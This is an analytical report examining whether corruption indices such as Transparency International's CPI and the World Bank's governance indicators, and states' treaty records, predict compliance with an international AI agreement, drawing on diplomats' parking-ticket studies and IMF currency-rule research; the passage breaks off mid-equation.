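# Corruption indices and treaty records as predictors of whether states would keep an AI agreement

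## What the indices measure and what keeping a treaty involves

An international agreement on AI would commit states to limit or supervise the development and use of advanced AI systems. Its negotiators would want to know which of the states whose signatures matter would keep it. Nobody can observe a government's future conduct, so planners look for a proxy, and two are readily available. One is a score for the integrity of a country's institutions. The best known is the Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI), which the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International has published since 1995. The other is a state's treaty record, meaning its history of signing, ratifying, reporting under, violating and leaving treaties, especially the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which most states renounce nuclear weapons.

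Corruption indices and treaty records are both plausible predictors of whether a state would keep an AI agreement. A government whose customs officers take bribes will struggle to control what crosses its border, including computer chips, and a government that has cheated on one promise may well cheat on the next. Whether this reasoning holds depends on what corruption indices measure and on what people mean when they say that a state failed to keep a treaty, which can be several quite different things.

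### Inability, breach and exit

Suppose an agreement requires each party to register the large data centres in its territory and to license the biggest training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. A government can sign this in good faith and still be unable to comply, even if its leaders want to. It may have no inspectors who understand the equipment, no law that requires companies to let inspectors in, or a licensing office that sells approvals. Such a state lacks governance capacity, the ability to make rules, apply them and get them obeyed within its territory.

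In a deliberate breach, a state's leaders decide to violate the agreement, usually in secret, while the state remains a party to it, because they want what it forbids and want everyone else to keep complying. A hidden programme needs scientists, money, suppliers and years of secrecy, which a state with strong institutions can provide more easily than one with weak institutions.

Many treaties also let a state withdraw after giving notice, which ends its obligations without violating the treaty. Withdrawal can harm the remaining parties as much as a breach, though they will know about it.

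A corruption score has a fair chance of reflecting a state's inability to comply, since officials who sell building permits will probably sell permits for data centres too. The case that it predicts deliberate breach is much weaker. Leaders who face auditors, courts and a free press may find illegal programmes harder to run, and several of the surveys behind the CPI do cover that kind of accountability. But the surveys mostly measure whether officials use their posts for private gain, and the people who run a secret weapons programme may be honest about money and think of themselves as patriots. Governments withdraw from treaties when leaders change, when a new threat appears or when the agreement no longer serves their interests, and it is hard to see how the level of bribery affects any of these.

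Some failures to comply come partly from inability and partly from choice, as when a government prefers not to look at what a favoured company is doing. Private companies train most of the leading AI models, so an AI agreement could produce many such cases.

### From survey answers to a CPI score

Transparency International builds its index from other people's judgements and conducts no surveys for it. The source list for the *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* names 13 sets of these judgements. World Bank staff rate 77 poorer countries. Analysts at firms such as the Economist Intelligence Unit and the PRS Group rate countries for investors. Academic projects and foundations recruit country experts. Three of the sources poll business executives. One of these, the World Economic Forum, asks them to rate from 1 to 7 how common it is for firms to pay bribes over imports, utilities, taxes, public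 contracts and court rulings. Another, the Asian consultancy PERC, just asks them to grade the problem of corruption in the country where they work. The ratings firm S&P covers the most countries and territories, at 207, and PERC covers the fewest, with 16 in the Asia-Pacific region plus the United States.

These ratings arrive on incompatible scales. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index Technical Methodology Note* (2025), which covers the 2024 edition, gives the conversion. The statisticians first turn every source the same way round, multiplying by −1 the three on which a high number means more corruption. For each source they then work out a mean, *m*, and a standard deviation, *s* (roughly, how far a typical country lies from the mean), in a baseline year. There is a wrinkle here. A source that covers only rich countries would have a high mean, and an averagely clean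 European state would come out of it looking mediocre. So the statisticians use linear regression on the sources with the widest coverage to estimate what each source would have given the countries it left out. These estimates help to fix *m* and *s* and play no further part. A country's raw rating *x* then becomes

rescaled score = 45 + 20 × (*x* − *m*) / *s*

with anything below 0 or above 100 cut back to the limit. A rating exactly at the baseline mean turns into 45, and one that is a standard deviation better turns into 65. The 45 and the 20 tie the scale to 2012, the first year from which anyone can compare scores over time.

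The CPI score is the simple average of a country's available rescaled scores, rounded to a whole number. A country needs at least three of these scores to be included. Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note* for the 2025 edition lists the same steps.

Indonesia's 2025 score can serve as a worked example because an Indonesian news report, VOI's *Indonesia Corruption Perception Index 2025 Drops 3 Points to Score 34*, gives all nine numbers behind it.

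| Source | Indonesia's rescaled score, 2025 |
|---|---|
| World Economic Forum executive survey | 65 |
| PERC executive survey | 34 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 34 |
| PRS Group | 33 |
| S&P Global Insights | 32 |
| Bertelsmann Transformation Index | 30 |
| World Justice Project | 27 |
| IMD executive survey | 26 |
| Varieties of Democracy | 23 |

The nine scores add up to 304 and average 33.8, which rounds to Indonesia's published score of 34, down from 37 the year before. All but the World Economic Forum's lie between 23 and 34, and without it Indonesia would have scored 30. The Forum's score and IMD's are 39 points apart, which is a little disconcerting because both come from polls of business executives in the first eight months of 2025. IMD's score had also dropped 19 points in a year, which by itself lowered Indonesia's overall score by about two points.

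Transparency International reports a margin of error with each score. The formula is

standard error = (σ / √*n*) × √((*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1))

where σ is the standard deviation of the country's own source scores, *n* the number of sources that cover it and *N* the full set of 13. For Indonesia σ is about 12.3 and *n* is 9, which gives a standard error of about 2.4. Multiplying by 1.645 yields the 90 per cent confidence interval, 3.9 points on either side, or roughly 30 to 38.

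The 2018 edition added the second factor in that formula on the advice of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which had audited the index. This factor treats the 13 sources as the entire population, so a country covered by all 13 would have a standard error of zero however much they disagreed. No country is covered by all 13, since some of the sources are regional. The interval describes how far a country's sources differ from one another, so an error that all of them shared would not widen it.

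The 2025 Corruption Perceptions Index, published on 10 February 2026, scores 182 countries and territories, according to Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI*. The average score is 42, down from 43, which is the first fall in more than ten years, according to Transparency International Ukraine. It also reports that 122 countries score below 50. Only five score above 80, down from 12 in the past, according to Transparency International's press release *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026). Denmark has the highest score, 89, and South Sudan and Somalia share the lowest, 9.

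Much of the world therefore sits in a crowded stretch of the scale where differences of a few points mean little. Ukraine's 36 falls inside Indonesia's interval. Ukraine had gained a point since the previous edition, and Transparency International's Ukrainian chapter found that one of its eight sources had risen by five points, one had fallen by two and six had not changed. The net gain of three points averages less than half a point across the eight sources, and rounding turned it into a full point. Transparency International warns that small changes are not usually significant and marks the ones that are.

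### The Worldwide Governance Indicators

The World Bank's six Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) are broader than the CPI. They cover voice and accountability, political stability and absence of violence, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law, and control of corruption (Kaufmann and Kraay, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, 2024). The 2024 update combined 35 sources for 214 economies, and these sources, like the CPI's, capture perceptions. If the worry is that a state will be unable to keep an agreement, government effectiveness and rule of law seem more relevant than bribery.

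The CPI gives every available source the same weight, whereas the WGI weight each source by its estimated precision and its coverage. A 2025 revision of the WGI added a scale from 0 to 100, anchored to fixed benchmark countries, to the older scale centred on zero.

The CPI and the WGI rely mostly on the same evidence, so a negotiator who finds that they put a state in the same place has little independent confirmation. *Control of Corruption Indicator*, a guide from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency that relies on the WGI, lists the sources behind the WGI's control-of-corruption score. They include 11 of the CPI's 13 sources, although the two indices use different products from the Economist Intelligence Unit. Transparency International takes S&P's ratings from the WGI portal because the company stopped supplying them directly in 2015. The WGI add polls of ordinary people,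 such as the Afrobarometer and the Gallup World Poll.

### What critics object to, and what the makers reply

Critics of the CPI mainly complain that it records opinions instead of incidents. Transparency International answers that corruption is illegal and hidden, and comes to light only through scandals or prosecutions. This is a good partial answer, because a count of convictions would make a country with busy prosecutors look worse than one where nobody investigates. Experts can instead treat convictions as a sign that a country is fighting corruption, and they apparently did so in Ukraine. Transparency International's Ukrainian chapter credits a five-point rise in one of the index's sources to the anti-corruption agencies and court that had pursued high officials in 2023 and 2024.

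However, opinions lag behind events. Ukraine's 2025 score drew on assessments dating back to January 2023. S&P's ratings were from the last quarter of 2023, Freedom House had stopped publishing the report that the index uses, and a large scandal in the autumn of 2025 broke too late to count. If a government changes character shortly before a treaty conference, its score may take a couple of years to reflect the change.

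The sources behind an index may also share errors. Analysts at different firms may read the same newspapers and one another's reports, and averaging cannot remove a mistake they all make. Combining sources offsets the errors of any single one only to the extent that the errors are independent. Kaufmann and Kraay, who created the WGI, devote part of their 2024 paper to correlated errors of perception and to how far the results depend on the weights. The World Bank's *Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) page encourages users to look at the individual indicators beneath the composite, which is sound advice but gives up much of the convenience of a single score.

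The CPI also covers only the public sector. It leaves out tax fraud, money laundering, the lawyers and accountants who help with either, and corruption inside private companies. Transparency International acknowledges these limits and points readers to its other work, such as a report on how well countries act against foreign bribery. Its Ukrainian chapter adds that some top scorers, including Switzerland (80) and Singapore (84), help move corrupt money from elsewhere across borders. This gap matters more for an AI agreement than for most treaties, because a company could conceal a training run from a government whose ministries are free of corruption.

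The Corruption Perceptions Index barely covers defence or secret programmes. Among the questions that Transparency International lists for the 13 sources, only one mentions the armed forces, a World Justice Project item on whether the police and the military use public office for private gain. That item makes up a quarter of one source. For a country with nine sources, such as Indonesia, it accounts for one thirty-sixth of the score, or less than 3 per cent, and part of that reflects the police. No question covers whether the state runs programmes that it conceals from other states, which Transparency International never set out to measure.

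### A score as a gate: the Millennium Challenge Corporation

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government agency, has for years used a corruption score to decide which countries to make agreements with. It signs "compacts", which are large multi-year grants, with poorer countries it judges to be relatively well governed. Like someone negotiating an AI agreement, the MCC has to choose partners before it knows whether they will keep their commitments.

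The Millennium Challenge Corporation draws up a scorecard for each candidate country. Through fiscal year 2025, its rules made the WGI control-of-corruption indicator a "hard hurdle", so a country that failed it failed the whole scorecard. The pass mark was the median of the country's income group. The agency had considered the CPI but preferred the WGI. Its *Progress made to Strengthen the Application of the Control of Corruption Indicator* (2016) explains that the CPI offered only expert perceptions of the public sector and gave governments little idea of what to fix.

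Using a median as the pass mark only tests how a country compares with others in its group. In fiscal year 2026 the median for the middle income group was −0.57 on the WGI scale, so a country could pass with a score well below the world average of about zero. That is acceptable to an aid agency, which wants to find the better governed among poor countries. But knowing that a state scores better than others in its income group is of little help to a negotiator who needs that particular state to comply.

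The rule has since loosened. Under the Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a country must pass at least 11 of 22 indicators, including personal freedom and either control of corruption or government accountability. A Devex news report, *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria*, singled out corruption as the area where the criteria had weakened. The programme continues. The board chose Ecuador in December 2025 (*Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026*), and the corporation requested $609 million for fiscal year 2027 in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). Scorecards for 2027 use the 2026 update of the WGI, which largely reflects conditions in 2025.

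A pass-fail test of this kind is least reliable near the cut-off. Every WGI score is the midpoint of a range of plausible values. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, objected that the agency ranks countries by the midpoints alone and so finds sharper differences between them than the data support. If errors follow a bell curve and the median stays fixed, a country whose true score is exactly at the cut-off has an even chance of passing, and a country one standard error above it still has about a one-in-six chance of failing.

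This happened to Benin, which slipped from just above the median to just below it for fiscal year 2014. The Millennium Challenge Corporation could find no clear change of policy to explain the drop, but its board declined to re-select Benin that year and asked the government for concrete steps, including money and powers for a new anti-corruption commission and asset declarations by senior officials. Benin passed again a year later and signed its second compact in September 2015. The agency admits that it cannot show the reforms caused the recovery. It also says that a country can fail without governing any worse if its income group changes, the WGI data are revised, a source is added to them, or the median rises.

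By 2016 the agency had suspended or terminated assistance or eligibility ten times, each time because of a severe decline in democratic rights, such as a coup or a stolen election, and never because of a collapse in the corruption score. This is weak evidence that the score failed to pick good partners, because the agency had already excluded the countries that scored worst. More directly, Dunning, Karver and Kenny (2014) found in *Hating on the Hurdle* that the indicator has no strong relation to progress in development, and that governance scores for whole countries are not strong determinants of how aid projects perform. They proposed that the agency replace the hurdle with measures specific to each country and sector.

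### What the NPT requires, and how people count treaty records

The other proxy is based on behaviour instead of opinion, and for arms control the natural record to examine is that of the NPT. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has about 190 parties. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China and the Soviet Union, whose seat Russia took over) promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to build them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All the others promise not to acquire such weapons and to accept inspection of their civilian nuclear material. In exchange, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

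Each non-nuclear party signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handles verification, and declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they count, sample and film. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, based on a model text from 1997, that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that a state has not complied with its safeguards agreement, it reports the matter to the United Nations Security Council. The IAEA does not judge whether the five nuclear-armed parties are disarming, and the treaty gives that task to no other body.

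A state's treaty record can count ratifications, reports or findings of violation. Ratifications are the easiest to count, but under the NPT they are nearly useless because almost every state has ratified. Counting the reports a state submitted complete and on time is more useful. But a late report often means an understaffed ministry, so this count tends to measure capacity, which the governance scores are already meant to measure. Findings of violation come closest to what a negotiator wants to know, but they require someone to detect the violation and a political body to agree to declare it, so a state that cheats successfully has a clean record.

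A treaty record should count withdrawals separately from violations. Otherwise, a state that left openly will rank beside one that stayed and cheated, although the two call for different precautions. Inspection helps against cheating. Planners also have to prepare for withdrawals by considering notice periods and what the other states would do next.

One statistical problem with any treaty record is the selection effect, which arises because states mostly join agreements they already meant to keep. A country with no nuclear ambitions loses nothing by renouncing nuclear weapons, so its decades of perfect compliance are weak evidence of how it would treat a promise that was against its interests. The states with the most to lose may never sign, and then they have no record of compliance or violation.

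The other mistake is to neglect the base rate, which is how common an outcome is before anyone consults a predictor. Suppose four of a treaty's 100 parties cheat. A forecaster who predicts that everyone will comply is right about 96 of them but identifies no cheats. If a planner instead flags the 20 parties with the lowest governance scores, and three of the four cheats are among them, the planner wrongly flags 17 states, misses one cheat and is right about only 82 parties. The flag is still useful, because a flagged state is nearly four times as likely to cheat as a party picked at random (15 per cent against 4). This could help in deciding where to send inspectors first, but it would be a poor reason to exclude a state.

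### Three tests for a proxy

A proxy for future compliance should pass three tests, and each asks more than the one before.

1. *It measures what it names.* The CPI names perceived corruption in the public sector, and for that it is a reasonable instrument with a known margin of error. It fails the test as soon as someone relabels it "trustworthiness". A treaty record that names compliance has a similar weakness, since what it contains is violations that somebody detected.

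2. *It predicts conduct across states.* States with better scores or cleaner records should in fact keep agreements more often, by a margin that beats the base rate, and the comparison has to allow for who chose to join. It also has to allow for wealth. Richer countries do better on governance indicators in general, which is why the MCC compares candidates only within income groups, and a score that merely tracked income would add nothing to a table of national incomes.

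3. *It still predicts in a new field.* A score that forecasts whether officials obey small rules at home may or may not forecast what a government does about plutonium, and success with plutonium may not carry over to AI, where the temptations differ, private firms own much of the equipment and inspectors have far less practice. Only cases from several fields can settle this, and they are most useful where the rule was clear and someone kept count of who broke it.

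## Diplomats' parking tickets in New York

New York City police ticketed diplomats' cars like anyone else's, but until late 2002 the city could do nothing if a diplomat with immunity ignored the ticket. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats at the United Nations left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines totaling over $18 million. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, the economists Fisman and Miguel (2007) treated this as a natural experiment, a situation in which comparable people happen to face the same conditions.

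Diplomats from different countries parked under very similar conditions. Some 87 per cent of the missions were within a mile of UN headquarters, so their staff competed for the same few parking spaces. No diplomat faced a penalty, so differences in enforcement cannot explain differences in behaviour. Studies of corruption often have trouble separating the two, because countries with relaxed attitudes to corruption often have weak enforcement too. Nearly every state sends diplomats to the UN whatever it thinks of parking rules, so there is also little of the selection effect that distorts treaty records. Drivers held back mainly because of their sense of how an official should behave.

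### How well the score predicted the tickets

Fisman and Miguel compared the unpaid tickets of 149 countries' missions with the 1998 WGI control-of-corruption score, reversing its sign so that a higher number means more corruption. The WGI score has a 0.97 correlation with Transparency International's CPI for the same year, so the study in effect tests the CPI as well.

Their basic model, leaving out the constant, is

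log(expected unpaid tickets) = 0.48 × corruption − 4.41 × enforcement + 0.05 × diplomats

where "enforcement" is 0 before November 2002 and 1 afterwards, and "diplomats" is the size of the mission. (It is a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary more than chance alone would make them.) Nigeria scored 1.01 and Norway −2.35, a difference of 3.36. Multiplying by 0.48 gives 1.61, and a drop of 1.61 in the logarithm means about 80 per cent fewer tickets. The estimate is not very precise. Its standard error of 0.18 puts the 95 per cent confidence interval at roughly 35 to 94 per cent fewer.

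Adding national income to the model, to account for richer countries' ability to rent more parking spaces, raised the corruption coefficient slightly, to 0.57. The pattern also held for tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN, and for cars blocking fire hydrants, which is rarely accidental. But in an earlier version of the study, *Cultures of Corruption* (Fisman and Miguel, 2006), which used a simpler model, controlling for income nearly halved the coefficient, and a more flexible income control left it statistically insignificant.

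The averages conceal some odd cases. The figures below come from the 2007 paper.

| Country | Diplomats in 1998 | Corruption score (higher = more corrupt) | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before November 2002 | The same, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 9 | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 24 | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 6 | 0.50 | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
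| Italy | 16 | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| China | 69 | 0.14 | 9.6 | 0.07 |
| France | 29 | −1.75 | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| Russia | 86 | 0.69 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Germany | 52 | −2.21 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Colombia | 16 | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Japan | 47 | −1.16 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Norway | 12 | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Nine of the ten missions with the most unpaid tickets per diplomat came from countries with worse than average corruption scores. The exception was Kuwait, which had the highest rate of all, at nearly five per diplomat per week. Japan had almost the same corruption score as Kuwait and practically no unpaid tickets. Colombia and Bulgaria also had similar scores, but Colombian diplomats left no tickets unpaid while Bulgarian diplomats left an average of about 119 each per year.

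For a planner assessing one particular state, how much of the variation the corruption score explains matters more than its average effect. The raw correlation between the score and tickets per diplomat was only 0.18, so the score accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation. A few very large counts, such as Kuwait's, probably lower that figure. On a logarithmic scale, which reduces their influence, the 2006 paper put the share at 19 per cent. That is respectable for social science but leaves about four-fifths of the differences between missions unexplained.

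Fear of trouble at home, rather than scruples, could also explain why diplomats from less corrupt countries behaved well. To test this, Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, almost none of which concerned diplomats from the outlet's own country. They also found that officials who collected tickets early in a posting did not go home sooner. These findings favour scruples as the explanation, but they don't settle the matter, since diplomats who feared punishment may have behaved well enough to avoid it.

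### Tickets and opinions of the United States

Fisman and Miguel's second main finding in the 2006 paper came from comparing unpaid tickets with a 2002 Pew Research Center survey of how favourably people in 42 of the countries viewed the United States. Where opinion was one standard deviation less favourable, diplomats had more than twice as many unpaid tickets, even with the corruption score held constant. If this is right, whether officials follow a rule depends partly on which country made it.

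The link between unfavourable views of the United States and unpaid tickets is shaky, though. Views were least favourable in Egypt, Pakistan, Jordan, Turkey and Lebanon. Egyptian and Pakistani diplomats were among the worst offenders, but Jordanians and Lebanese had few unpaid tickets and Turks had none. Nigeria was among the five countries with the most favourable views. By 2007 Fisman and Miguel had moved the result to a footnote because it did not hold up reliably in their new model.

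There is better evidence that political relations matter. Countries that received American economic aid had about half as many unpaid tickets as otherwise similar countries, although military aid made no clear difference. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, unpaid tickets temporarily fell by roughly 80 per cent, most sharply among diplomats from countries with large Muslim populations. Enforcement had not changed, and norms about corruption could not have changed within a week. Fisman and Miguel can only guess at the reasons, but diplomats may have feared harassment or bad publicity.

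### What happened when the city could take the plates

In October 2002 the State Department allowed New York to strip the diplomatic plates from any car with three or more unpaid tickets. The city had already punished 30 countries as a warning to others. Congress had also provided for deducting 110 per cent of a country's parking debt from its foreign aid, but no one ever made the deduction.

Unpaid tickets fell by more than 98 per cent, from an average of 978 per mission in the five years before the change to 11 in the three years after. Most of the fall came from diplomats parking illegally less often rather than paying more of their tickets. When Fisman and Miguel counted paid tickets as well, their estimate still implied a fall of about 97 per cent.

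In the model, enforcement lowered the logarithm of expected tickets by 4.41, while the difference between Nigeria's and Norway's corruption scores corresponds to a change of 1.61. The difference between the most and least corrupt countries in the sample, about 4.2 points on the index, corresponds to 2.0. Once their plates were at risk, Nigerian diplomats left 0.44 tickets a year unpaid, fewer than German diplomats had before enforcement.

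Even with enforcement, missions from countries with worse corruption scores had more unpaid tickets than others, by about the same ratio as before. But there were now only a handful of unpaid tickets, so the difference mattered little to the city.

### Other cities and other ways of grouping countries

*Narrow Replication of Fisman and Miguel's (2007a) 'Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement'* (Albergaria and Fávero, 2017) confirmed the basic result with a model that accounts for the many missions with no unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel had found a similar relationship among embassies in London between 1998 and 2002.

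In *Law abiding diplomats*, Alvarez-Franco and Restrepo-Tobón (2019) studied embassies in Washington, D.C., which left about 7,000 tickets unpaid between 1997 and 2011. They object to calling this corruption, since the embassy and not the diplomat avoids the bill, and they prefer the WGI rule-of-law score as a predictor. They found that a rise from Rwanda's score to Australia's was associated with about 74 per cent fewer unpaid tickets, or 61 per cent fewer without the four worst embassies. The choice of index hardly matters, since the rule-of-law and corruption scores have a correlation of 0.94 and a comparable rise in the corruption score is associated with about 70 per cent fewer unpaid tickets.

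Washington had penalties on paper throughout. Since 1994 the State Department could have refused to renew the registration of a car with tickets unpaid for over a year, but Alvarez-Franco and Restrepo-Tobón found no evidence that it ever did. This lack of enforcement may be why the corruption score still predicted so much there.

The Washington figures also make Kuwait's record harder to explain. Its embassy there, with about 19 diplomats, left 8 tickets unpaid in 14 years, while its nine diplomats in New York left more than 2,000 unpaid each year. Both missions represented the same government with the same corruption score, so differences between the missions, perhaps in their habits or ambassadors, must have mattered a good deal, and a national score can't measure those differences.

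Other national figures also predict the tickets. Alvarez-Franco and Restrepo-Tobón describe a 2011 paper in which Jones and Nye found that national average IQ predicted them better than the corruption index did. Estimates of national IQ are much disputed, but corruption scores correlate with schooling as well as wealth, and 149 countries are too few to separate all such influences.

In *Caught in the Act but Not Punished*, Jensenius and Wood (2016) reanalyzed the ticket data to ask whether corruption is the right trait to measure. They suspected that diplomats' behavior depends instead on whether powerful people in their home country expect to be punished when caught. To test this, they took four groups of countries drawn up by the political scientist Michael Johnston and calculated the unpaid tickets per diplomat per month before enforcement.

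| Group | Examples | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per month | Diplomats with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence markets: established democracies with strong rule of law | Germany, Japan | 0.14 | 92% |
| Elite cartels: elites collude within fairly strong institutions | Italy, South Korea | 0.70 | 77% |
| Oligarchs and clans: weak institutions, rival powerful families | Russia, Colombia | 1.06 | 80% |
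| Official moguls: rulers who answer to nobody | China, Kuwait | 1.91 | 61% |

Countries run by oligarchs and clans have similar corruption scores to countries run by official moguls, but diplomats from the second group had nearly twice as many unpaid tickets. The grouping also helps explain why Kuwait had so many unpaid tickets despite a fairly good corruption score, since its ruling elite had little to fear from the courts. However, the three worst missions in New York (Kuwait, Egypt and Chad) all represent countries in the official moguls group, so a few embassies may account for much of the gap.

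Jensenius and Wood are probably too generous in concluding that most diplomats paid their tickets even though nobody could make them. Diplomats left about 92 per cent of their tickets unpaid by Fisman and Miguel's totals, so a diplomat with no unpaid tickets had more likely received few tickets than paid many. Only about 18,000 of the unpaid tickets can be tied to named individuals, so some diplomats who appear to have none may have been driving cars registered to their missions.

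Diplomats' good behaviour declined over time, which is a more useful finding for anyone designing an agreement. Diplomats of every background, including those from countries with strong rule of law, had few unpaid tickets in their first three months in New York and more as time went on. Fisman and Miguel also found that violations rose with time in the city, although their two papers differ on whose restraint weakened faster. A state's good conduct in the first year of an unenforced agreement may therefore be a poor predictor of its conduct in the fifth.

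### From a diplomat's car to a government's decision

The officials who license data centres or check chip exports would be the closest equivalent to these diplomats in an AI agreement. They would know the rule, and any who broke it would act individually and for a small personal gain. The parking tickets are good evidence that a corruption score helps somewhat to predict how such officials would behave, and better evidence that a credible penalty matters more than the score.

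A cabinet may decide to run a forbidden programme for reasons other than private gain. Parking tickets cannot show how well a corruption score predicts such decisions. A charge in London provides a closer test, because governments, rather than drivers, often decide whether to pay it.

Since 2003 London has charged vehicles to enter its centre. Britain regards this congestion charge as a toll that diplomats owe. The BBC's *Diplomats owe £165m in London congestion charges* quotes the American embassy's position that it is "a tax from which diplomatic missions are exempt". A statement to Parliament by the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore (2025) lists diplomatic debts for both the congestion charge and parking fines. Saudi Arabia, Afghanistan and Nigeria owe the most in parking fines, while the United States and Japan each owe less than £10,000. The United States owes the most in congestion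 charges, £15.9 million, followed by China with £11.5 million and Japan with £10.9 million. Saudi Arabia owes £0.26 million.

These totals partly reflect the size of the embassies, so the exact order means little. But Japan, whose diplomats had a nearly spotless record in New York, has left millions unpaid in London, and Germany owes £4.8 million while the Netherlands owes £180. Well-governed states evidently behave very differently when payment depends on how a government interprets its obligations. The United States, for example, has openly refused to pay for years on legal grounds.

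The New York crackdown would also be hard to copy in an AI agreement. Police had already recorded every offence, and the host country could easily take away something that every diplomat wanted. An AI agreement would need new ways to detect and punish violations by states that may be as powerful as whoever is enforcing it. Britain has mostly relied on embarrassment. FCDO's *Requirement to Settle Debts* (2024), a Foreign Office note to embassies, warns that the ministry will name missions with large parking debts and may restrict the disposal of the cars concerned. The Foreign Office wrote to the missions again in April 2025. That July, the minister reported that some missions had agreed to pay, others had refused outright, and the congestion charge debt had fallen by £7,430, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary records.

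## Currency rules and the ban on torture

Diplomats who ignore parking tickets are acting for themselves, not for the governments that treaties bind. Researchers have yearly records of which member governments broke two treaties, one on foreign payments and one on torture. Political scientists have compared both records with ratings of each country's legal system.

### The duty to let payments through

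The International Monetary Fund (IMF), founded in 1945, lends to member countries that run short of foreign currency. Article VIII of its founding agreement forbids members to restrict "current" payments, such as money an importer owes a foreign supplier or interest a company owes a foreign bank. The authorities must make the foreign currency available for these payments. A government running out of dollars has a reason to break this rule, because rationing conserves its reserves and lets ministers decide who gets the dollars.

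IMF members choose whether to accept the duty in Article VIII, and new members can keep their existing restrictions indefinitely. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, estimated that a member had only an even chance of accepting Article VIII within its first 31 years. A government cannot withdraw its acceptance, so it can lawfully escape the duty only by leaving the IMF. The IMF can refuse to lend to members that break the rule but has rarely done so.

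Simmons used the IMF's yearly reports to record which countries restricted payments. Her analysis of compliance covers only countries that had accepted Article VIII, with 691 yearly observations from 1982 to 1995. She measured the rule of law on a scale from 0 to 6 in the *International Country Risk Guide*. The PRS Group, one of the firms whose data are used in the CPI, sells the guide to investors. Countries score high if they have strong courts and orderly successions of power, and low if people settle disputes by force.

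The table gives her estimates of how much each factor changed the probability that a country would break the rule. Each estimate except the one for borrowing is for a rise of two standard deviations in the factor, from somewhat below average to somewhat above.

| Factor | Change in the probability of a breach, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| More breaches by other countries in the region | +62 |
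| Stronger rule of law (2.3 to 5.7 on the scale) | −45 |
| More capable bureaucracy | +38 |
| Healthier balance of payments | −32 |
| Higher world interest rates (countries outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich states) | −30 |
| More volatile export and import prices | +28 |
| Borrowing from the IMF | +16 |

Democracy made no difference once Simmons had accounted for these factors.

The large rule-of-law effect is for a country that had restricted payments very recently and could easily do so again. In Simmons's equation, raising the rule-of-law score from 2.3 to 5.7 cuts the odds of a breach to about a seventh of what they were. For such a country, the probability falls from roughly 72 to 28 per cent. For a country that has complied for years and has a 4 per cent chance of a breach, it falls to a little under 1 per cent, so a better score would hardly change the forecast.

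States with more capable bureaucracies broke the currency rule more often. Simmons's explanation is that rationing foreign currency takes skilled officials, so a government without them cannot do it even if it wants to. This matters for general governance scores because countries with good courts tend to have good civil services too, and in Simmons's equation the opposite effects of the two nearly cancel out. A country that scores one point higher on both scales has only about 11 per cent lower odds of a breach. A score that blended legal and administrative quality would have predicted very little here, although each predicted a lot separately.

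The measurements also have problems. According to the guide's description of the scale, new leaders in low-scoring countries may be less willing to honour their predecessors' obligations. The raters may therefore have been partly judging whether a country keeps its promises, which is what the score is supposed to predict. The IMF's board can also make a restriction lawful by temporarily approving it, but Simmons did not separate approved restrictions from the others.

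Individual countries' records are mixed. Iceland restricted payments in nine of its 14 years under Article VIII, and Britain did so from 1967 to 1971. Denmark and Germany had perfect records, but so did Russia and Yemen. Simmons warns that some of the perfect records cover only a few years.

The strongest predictor was what other countries in the region did. Simmons thinks this is because investors compare similar countries. A government looks unreliable if it restricts payments when its neighbours don't, but if they do too, it seems to be coping with a crisis, and investors can hardly punish them all. Shared economic trouble could produce the same pattern, though Simmons's controls for economic conditions make that less likely. A score that rates each state separately cannot capture this influence. If AI agreements work in a similar way, a conspicuous breach by another state could change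 a government's conduct more than a difference in the quality of its own courts would.

### Did signing change anything?

Simmons also tested whether accepting Article VIII changed how governments behaved. Comparing countries in similar economic conditions, she estimated that those that had not accepted it had an 87 per cent chance of restricting payments, against 69 per cent for those that had. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country lifted its restrictions and had almost disappeared after six years.

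Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that this comparison resembles a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. Countries that had accepted the duty restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years she studied, and the others did so in 76 per cent. But most of the improvement came before countries signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the last four years before signing. The IMF usually encouraged a country to sign only after it had removed its restrictions. Even long before they signed, future signers restricted payments less than countries that never did. The treaty may have separated willing countries from unwilling ones without making them do anything they would not have done anyway.

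Some of the differences between signers and others are measurable, such as growth and reserves, and an ordinary regression can take them into account. The difficulty comes from differences that nobody can measure, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets. Von Stein dealt with these by estimating three equations together:

tendency to sign = *θ* + *wγ* + *μ*

tendency of signers to restrict = *α*<sub>S</sub> + *x*<sub>S</sub>*β*<sub>S</sub> + *ε*<sub>S</sub>

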